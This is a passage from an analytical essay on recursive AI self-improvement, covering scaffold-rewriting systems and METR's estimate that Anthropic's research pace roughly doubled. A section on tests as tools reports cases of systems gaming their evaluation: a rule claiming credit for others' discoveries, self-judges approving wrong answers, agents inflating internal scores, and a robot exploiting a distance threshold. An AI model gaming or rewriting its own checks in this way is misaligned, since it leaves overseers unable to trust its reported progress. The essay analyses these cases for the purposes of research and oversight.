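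STOP was one of the four, and its results differed between GPT-4 and weaker models. In the other three, the later improver did better. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, while an improver that had revised its own methods raised it by 7.2 points on the same budget. This is direct evidence that a system's improved tools can make its next improvement larger.

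Tan and colleagues have shown only one step of improvement. To show that the loop keeps getting stronger, they would have to use the better improver to produce another improver, repeat the comparison, and find that the advantage kept growing. Wen's September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but that nobody has shown reliable acceleration.

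### Does a fixed model run out of improvements?

Ord predicted that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of gains, and the AIDE² run roughly fits that prediction. Five of the run's seven improvements came in the first 47 rewrites and two in the remaining 52. On two of the four outside benchmarks, version 47 did better than the final version. Two more full runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

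Other results suggest that scaffolds have more room for improvement than Ord's argument implies. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that a system called ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the model, cutting the failure rate by almost two-thirds. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax revised a programming scaffold for 100 rounds without human help and gained 30% on the company's own tests.

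Some of these gains may have simpler causes. A scaffold can become fitted to the tasks used to select it, or it can make the model use more computing on each task, for example by having it try five times and pick the best answer. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates these effects and finds that one or the other explains a large share of the gain in many settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares evolving a scaffold with using the same budget for more attempts. According to *Dalek*'s account of research on this question, evolving the scaffold doesn't consistently give better results.

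The Mendel Gödel Machine, a descendant of Zhang and colleagues' system, improved much less on new tasks than on the tasks that guided its changes. Its accuracy on those 60 programming tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, according to Chen and colleagues. On two sets of new tasks, the gains were 10.0 and 13.3 points. A rival system's evolved scaffold lost 3.4 points on one of those sets. AIDE²'s gains are more convincing because its fixed budgets rule out extra spending and the gains carried over to outside tasks.

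The curves can't settle Ord's claim, because a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten eventually. A flat curve may mean that the model can't find a better scaffold, or only that the test has no hard problems left. STOP supports the claim more clearly, because the same loop improves results with GPT-4 and worsens them with a weaker model. This suggests that how far a scaffold can improve depends on the model.

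AIDE² needed about two hours per rewrite, much longer than the seconds Ord estimates it may take to find a better scaffold, mostly because it had to evaluate each new version. In research that 虎嗅网 summarizes under the name "RSI Tax", checking accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of such loops. Even if the AI could write its proposals for free, the total cost would fall by only about 6% to 25%.

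Part of Harris's limit remains even when people are no longer involved, because each new tool must still be tried out. The trials may be far shorter than they were at Intel, and some are wasteful, since simple alternatives in the same research had the model generate about two-thirds less text. But Srikanth and colleagues conclude that automating the work moves part of the bottleneck from engineers' time to computing.

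### When the loop also retrains the model

Changing the model could remove Ord's ceiling. A scaffold can teach an agent a new method by adding instructions, but the model has to read them every time, so they take up space and cost money. Tan and colleagues describe a system that extends the scaffold, collects examples of the new method working, trains the model on them and then deletes the extension. The system keeps the skill and has room in the scaffold for the next one.

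Training, however, makes each round longer. In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon let AI agents run the later training of a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Eight agents worked in parallel in each round. Seven tried different changes to the data or training method, and one repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance. Another agent then wrote the search plan for the next round. The four rounds took several weeks.

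| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry on the leaderboard scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. Its gains per round were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. That is a strong result for agents with no human help during the run, but the gains did not accelerate. There was little reason to expect them to, because the model the agents trained was not the one doing the research, and every round restarted from the same human-checked code, with only the search plan and a log of findings carried over.

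Shi and colleagues chose this arrangement after a more natural one failed. They first built a team of specialist agents, one each for data, training and evaluation, which continued from one another's unfinished work. Small, unnoticed differences accumulated until nobody could tell which change had caused which result. Researchers can average out such noise with little compute when a model trains in five minutes, but at this scale every repeat is another full training run.

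The loop in *EvoTrainer* (2026) also revised the software that diagnoses training problems, which is much closer to the measuring tools Harris wrote about. On software engineering tasks, the resulting 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.39 points higher than one trained with a human-designed method. Without a swap test, we can't tell whether the revised diagnostics made later rounds more productive.

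Retraining doesn't prevent diminishing returns either. ECG-RSI, another system that Chen and colleagues discuss, revised its own training process for a model that reads heart recordings. Its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points. Each gain after the first was less than a quarter of the one before, much like the optimizing compiler whose k was 0.2. In a benchmark where agents tried to improve training data, 78% of searches that continued past their best result ended with a worse result.

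A different approach might avoid long training runs. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a model directly edited some of its 27 billion weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) while its training tools were switched off. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and a session took a few hours on a single chip.

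If such edits could build on one another, the time needed to produce each improved model might fall from months to hours. So far they haven't done so. Every session started from the original weights, and most of the reported sessions ended with the model withdrawing its edit. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. In an earlier experiment, the much stronger GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This shows how much a capable model can improve a weak one, but the small model did not go on to make edits itself.

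### What people still supply

In a paper posted in September 2026, Chinese researchers divide self-improvement into five levels. At the lowest, the AI carries out improvements that people have planned. At higher levels it identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and at the fifth it improves the improvement process itself. *Harness^2* (2026) quotes the paper's definition, under which changes count as recursive self-improvement only if they last and affect how the system makes, judges and keeps later changes. Karpathy's loop would not count under this definition, because its agent stayed the same.

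Most of the systems in this section rewrite themselves or something close to themselves, but within limits that people set:

| System | What it changed | What made the next change | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Its own improver | The changed improver | The model, tasks and scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | A changed version | The model, coding tests and rule for choosing versions |
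| AlphaEvolve | Programs for Google's AI work | The same system, with better models months later | The programs and scoring |
| Karpathy's loop | Training code for a small model | The same agent | The model to improve, score and time limit |
| AIDE² | A research agent | A fixed, human-built editor | Both models, tasks, budgets and hidden scores |
| A-Evolve-Training | A training recipe | Similar agents with a revised plan | The starting code, rules and leaderboard |
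| MetaRSI | Data, scaffold, model and its own methods | The changed system | Scored tasks and a sealed final test |

In every case people chose the goal and the test. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He called the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". Tan and colleagues' improver got better with no new hardware, so his requirements are stricter than the evidence supports, but they fairly describe the work these systems don't do themselves. Kayla Blomquist, a researcher at the University of Oxford, expected a gradual handover and thought there might never be an obvious last model built by humans.

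The September paper also warns that self-improvement is pointless if building and testing the next system costs more than the improvement is worth. People may therefore have to stop a loop that is still producing better systems.

### When the test is one of the tools

A system that is allowed to revise all its tools can also revise its tests, and so raise its score without improving. EURISKO's rule raised its score without improving by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues read, the system could change its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside standard for those changes.

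The simplest error comes from chance and can occur even when the test stays the same. Suppose 99 rewrites are all as good as the original, but chance typically moves each score up or down by 0.02. The best of them will score about 0.05 too high on average, so a loop that keeps the top scorer will seem to have made progress. When researchers in one study retested 23 winning candidates, 19 had average scores below their original ones. Testing each candidate more times reduces the error but makes every round longer or more expensive.

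A system can also learn to produce answers that its judge approves, even if they are wrong. In a study where a model graded its own answers, the share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Models from other developers accepted many of the same wrong answers, so using a different AI as the judge may not solve the problem.

A-Evolve-Training had a milder version of this problem in its third round. The agents raised their internal score from 0.84 to 0.93, mainly by training on the type of problem with the lowest scores, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The agent that wrote the search plan detected the mismatch and instructed the others to stop trying to raise the internal score. The internal score then fell while the leaderboard score rose.

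This is good evidence that an AI system can recognize a misleading test and change course. But the system could do so only because it had the leaderboard, which people had built and the agents couldn't edit. The agents also used the leaderboard to decide what to try next, so by the end it was no longer a fully independent check on their work.

AIDE² shows why banning all changes to tests would also be a mistake. One task's scoring program had a bug that made every test case fail if any one failed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed it. The fix was useful, but it could also have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of its progress than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

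AIDE² became more trustworthy in another respect as it improved. On a separate set of programming tasks, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents made code look fast in an isolated test without making it equally useful in a real program. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. They had not selected for a lower rate, though keeping the deciding score hidden may have favored agents whose solutions worked outside the test.

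The usual precaution is to keep a final test where the system can't change it, as Tan and colleagues did. This works best where a computer can easily check the answer. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 of them relied on automatic tests, simulations or attempts to reproduce a known result. Only one was in a field where success depends on expert judgment alone. A loop meant to improve AI research in general would need reliable tests for that kind of work too, and people haven't yet agreed on how to build them.

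Even a physical test can reward the wrong behavior. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system that accepted a change only after checking it in repeated trials, in new scenes and on a separate task. One test counted an object as reached once the robot arm came within a certain distance, so the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the task it was meant to learn, and people had repaired the testing software about twice for every skill the system accepted.

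## Whether AI development as a whole is speeding up

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold leaves a record of every attempt, so researchers can trace where its gains came from. An AI company is harder to judge, because people and agents there work on data, training methods, software and tests at once, and a large gain in one may do little for the next model. Outsiders can still see how much better each new model is than the last and how soon it arrives. If AI has loosened the limit Harris described and no other limit has replaced it, models should now be improving faster than they did when people did all the work.

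### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

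METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, figures on computing and headcount, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

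The calculation METR was able to publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the models' scores by date and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as before.

Some of the newest scores came from models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes these newer models.

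METR had reasons to expect less than a doubling of Anthropic's pace. Ideas get harder to find and progress has depended on ever larger training runs, so Anthropic would have needed a remarkable increase in something else to double it.

### What sped it up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the original pace.

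METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, which presumably accounts for part of its progress in both periods. But if compute grew at the same rate as before, it can't explain why the slope doubled. The finding leaves open how much of the speedup came from spending more on experiments or on running agents.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have sped up AI development. Luisa Rodriguez, who discussed the report on an 80,000 Hours podcast, says these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

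The timing fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. What Anthropic's researchers told METR also fits. Rodriguez quotes one who credited some of the company's best new leads to the ease with which staff can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This is close to the opposite of what Harris described at Intel. Still, a researcher who enjoys working this way will remember the successful ideas better than the failures.

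People still run the process. Researchers told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures, which show Claude doing almost none of the company's research work end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. In Ball's terms, this is weak recursion. METR measured how much faster a loop runs when the people in it have better tools. This is evidence about the human limit, but it doesn't show how fast the loop would run without people.

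### Other ways to read the scores

Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen and reports that, after allowing for the jump, the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on the index at 29 points a year, which would put the old one at about 15. If Ord is right, the underlying pace is about 21 points a year, and about 8 of last year's points came from the jump. Anthropic could get another jump, but it would have to pay for another much larger run each time.

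The same commenter had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, but not with a jump and no change of slope.

Another objection is that something other than coding agents may have caused the change of slope. In a comment on METR's report, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast, but in 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic had no such speedup in 2024 but had a very similar one in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same kind of training at scale only a year later.

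This is a serious problem for the 80% figure. OpenAI's speedup also lasted, with roughly steady progress at the new rate, so a change in training method can apparently sustain faster progress for a long time. The persistence of Anthropic's acceleration is therefore weaker evidence for AI assistance than it first appears. The industry's best scores didn't speed up twice, and METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up from an unusually slow start, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

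On the other side, Karthik Tadepalli, whose estimate of the returns to research came up earlier, tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli came away convinced.

| How the scores are read | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's range across different choices of data and method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
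| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Ord's allowance for the larger Mythos run | About 1.4 times |
| A jump at Mythos and a new slope, from dprkay | 1.63 times |

Every reading in the table has some acceleration in it, though at the lowest end it would be hard to notice.

The index also favors tasks a computer can grade, and developers train their models on those tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures of AI capability. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If that explanation is right, the pace of progress can double on one set of tests without changing on another.

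METR accepts that AECI may exaggerate real progress for this reason, and adds that scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum. But it thinks the index has sometimes understated what AI can do. Scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't risen much faster than before, yet AI has recently been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What Anthropic removed

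METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts and details about bottlenecks. METR disclosed the cuts and said the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded to Ord's objection by saying that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence it was allowed to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR did say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but critics can't examine that evidence. METR also said that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that people on its team disagreed.

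Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. His argument would apply to a description of a new training method, but it is harder to see how it applies to the size of a gain alone. However, METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing something.

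Anthropic might have wanted METR to find an acceleration, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like the idea of AI that builds AI. But it also had a reason to prefer a lower number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

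In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of the company's main indicators was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed its own threshold. This public shift toward METR's position makes it less likely that METR was repeating a flattering story.

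METR's independence had limits too. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team during the period. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR said criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

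### Eight times the code and twice the progress

A doubling looks small next to Anthropic's other figures, which were eight times as much code per engineer and, by the staff's own estimate in March, about four times as much output. By October, users of the most capable internal model estimated their own gain at about twelve times. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them on Slack without much thought and, Infobae reports, because an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

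The figures also use different baselines, so some of the gap between them would remain even if every figure were exact. Anthropic compared its code with what its engineers wrote between 2021 and 2024, and its staff compared their output with what they would produce without AI. METR compared progress with a period in which Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI.

Much of the rest of the gap between code and output is easy to explain. Programming is only part of research, AI may write longer programs than people do, and the extra programs are probably worth less on average than the ones researchers would have written anyway. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for the amount of code they write, though, so they have no obvious reason to inflate it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered what the eightfold rise would imply if each line were as useful and concise as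 before. Under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output in every model he tried. He presented this as his own view, and others at METR disagree.

Suppose code and other work combine as research labor and compute do when ρ is zero, and code has a weight of one-third. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. With a weight of one-half, it multiplies output by about 2.8.

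AI progress depends on computing power as well as staff output, so a gain in output does not speed up progress by the same factor. Redwood Research proposed a strict definition of AI making staff four times as productive. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one with no AI, in which its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping this much, but estimated that such a gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. METR later found a similar speedup, which may mean that the productivity gain was larger than Redwood Research believed, or that smaller gains speed up progress more than it estimated.

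Two explanations fit a drop from four to two almost equally well, but they lead to different expectations:

- **Waiting.** Part of each round doesn't speed up with the staff. If the steps happen one after another and a fourfold gain in staff speed makes progress 1.75 times as fast, a twelvefold gain makes it 2.1 times as fast, and no gain can take it past 2.3.
- **Duplication.** The extra work partly repeats itself, so progress rises with the square root of output. A fourfold gain makes progress 2 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain makes it about 3.5 times as fast, with no ceiling.

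If the October poll were accurate, METR's estimate would favor waiting, the more reassuring of the two. But METR doesn't trust the poll, and the range of its estimate goes up to 3. Also, a researcher who became twelve times as productive in October will mostly have improved models that come out later, so the effect would hardly appear yet in scores from the past year.

### Two sceptics, and what OpenAI and Google report

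The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in March 2026 that a self-improvement loop loses something at every step. Anthropic's figures look much like this, since half of the gain seems to be lost between code and output, and half of the remainder between output and progress. A loop can still accelerate if the share lost stays constant. If three-quarters of the gain were always lost, sixteen times as much code would still make progress four times as fast. Acceleration stops if the share lost grows as the gains grow, as in the waiting example, where tripling the staff's speedup from four times to twelve times raises the pace by only a fifth. Lambert's point therefore matters as a prediction about how that share will change, which a single year of data can't test.

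METR's report is evidence against Ramez Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of acceleration, at least for Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence against his estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling in strength would be enough. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and the gap between them suggests that the required increase is very uncertain.

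Naam has since made a different argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is in real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a person would need to do the tasks their AI systems complete. These tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones the systems complete are much shorter. The task length at which OpenAI's systems succeed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark trend would predict.

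This supports the doubt about checkable tasks, and it comes from real work rather than from a test. It is less clearly evidence against acceleration, because growth can be slower than a very fast forecast and still be faster than last year, and five months at one company is a short record. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, the company hasn't released any as detailed. He and METR are describing different companies as well as different kinds of task.

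OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher able to advance deep learning by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. This goal implies that OpenAI does not think it has such a system now. The hundredfold rise in the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding models shows how quickly it is giving them more work, but not how much its research benefits. Google's most specific figure is still the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time. That is a measured saving from a single change. Many such savings might add up to a good deal, but nobody outside Google can calculate the total.

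### After one doubling

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez describes the same path as two years of progress in one year, the next two years' worth in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. This is Solomonoff's halving series again, which would fit into two years in total. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

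The main question here is whether the pace keeps rising, and one doubling can't settle that. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year until October 2025. The rate might then have jumped to 29 points a year and stayed there, or it might have risen steadily from 15 to 43 over the following year. Both paths add 29 points in that year, and with noisy scores from a handful of models, they are hard to tell apart so far. In the second year, the first path adds another 29 points, while the second adds 57 if the rate keeps rising as before.

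A one-time improvement in tools, such as the optimizing compiler, would produce the first path. Only the second could be sustained strong recursion, and only if AI caused the rise. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had increased further in recent months, which it lists among the reasons its estimate could be too low. But nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress since late 2025 as roughly a straight line, as far as such sparse data can show.

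METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute, and found no significant obstacle. It has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as more details came in. The finding also doesn't show that progress will speed up, since a loop can continue at its new speed for years without accelerating.

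The staff polls allow a rough test against the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive, or double its productivity about every five points. At 29 points a year, productivity would have to double every two months. The staff's estimates rose from four times in March to twelve times in October, doubling roughly every four and a half months, or growing about 6.5% per point. The polls covered different groups, and Anthropic's index may not match Epoch AI's exactly. Still, even if these very enthusiastic reports are accurate, the loop was running at less than half the required strength.

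A perturbation test inside a company would provide better evidence. Anthropic could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others the previous one for a month, then compare how much each group improved training with the same compute budget. Programmers who refused to work without AI in METR's earlier trial might agree to use the previous model. The test would measure the size of AI's contribution without relying on anyone's impression of their own speed. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the contribution was growing, which is what matters for sustained recursion.

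It would also help to know the generation time. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about three months of each other, but each may not represent a full round of development. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and inferred that they are versions of the same pretrained models. The number of new names is therefore a poor measure of how often Anthropic completes a full round. It would be more useful to know when pretraining started for each model and which earlier model helped with the work.

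Researchers could supplement test scores with results that matter outside the tests. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR started doing this in August, when they went through public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security to see whether AI had made such discoveries more frequent. These records are uneven, but a company can't train a model on a discovery that nobody has made yet.

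McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. If the report gave yearly growth rates for staff, experiment compute and spending on agents, outsiders could work out how much faster progress has become for the same inputs, even if Anthropic didn't disclose the methods behind the gains. They could then check the 80% figure, for which they currently have to rely on METR.
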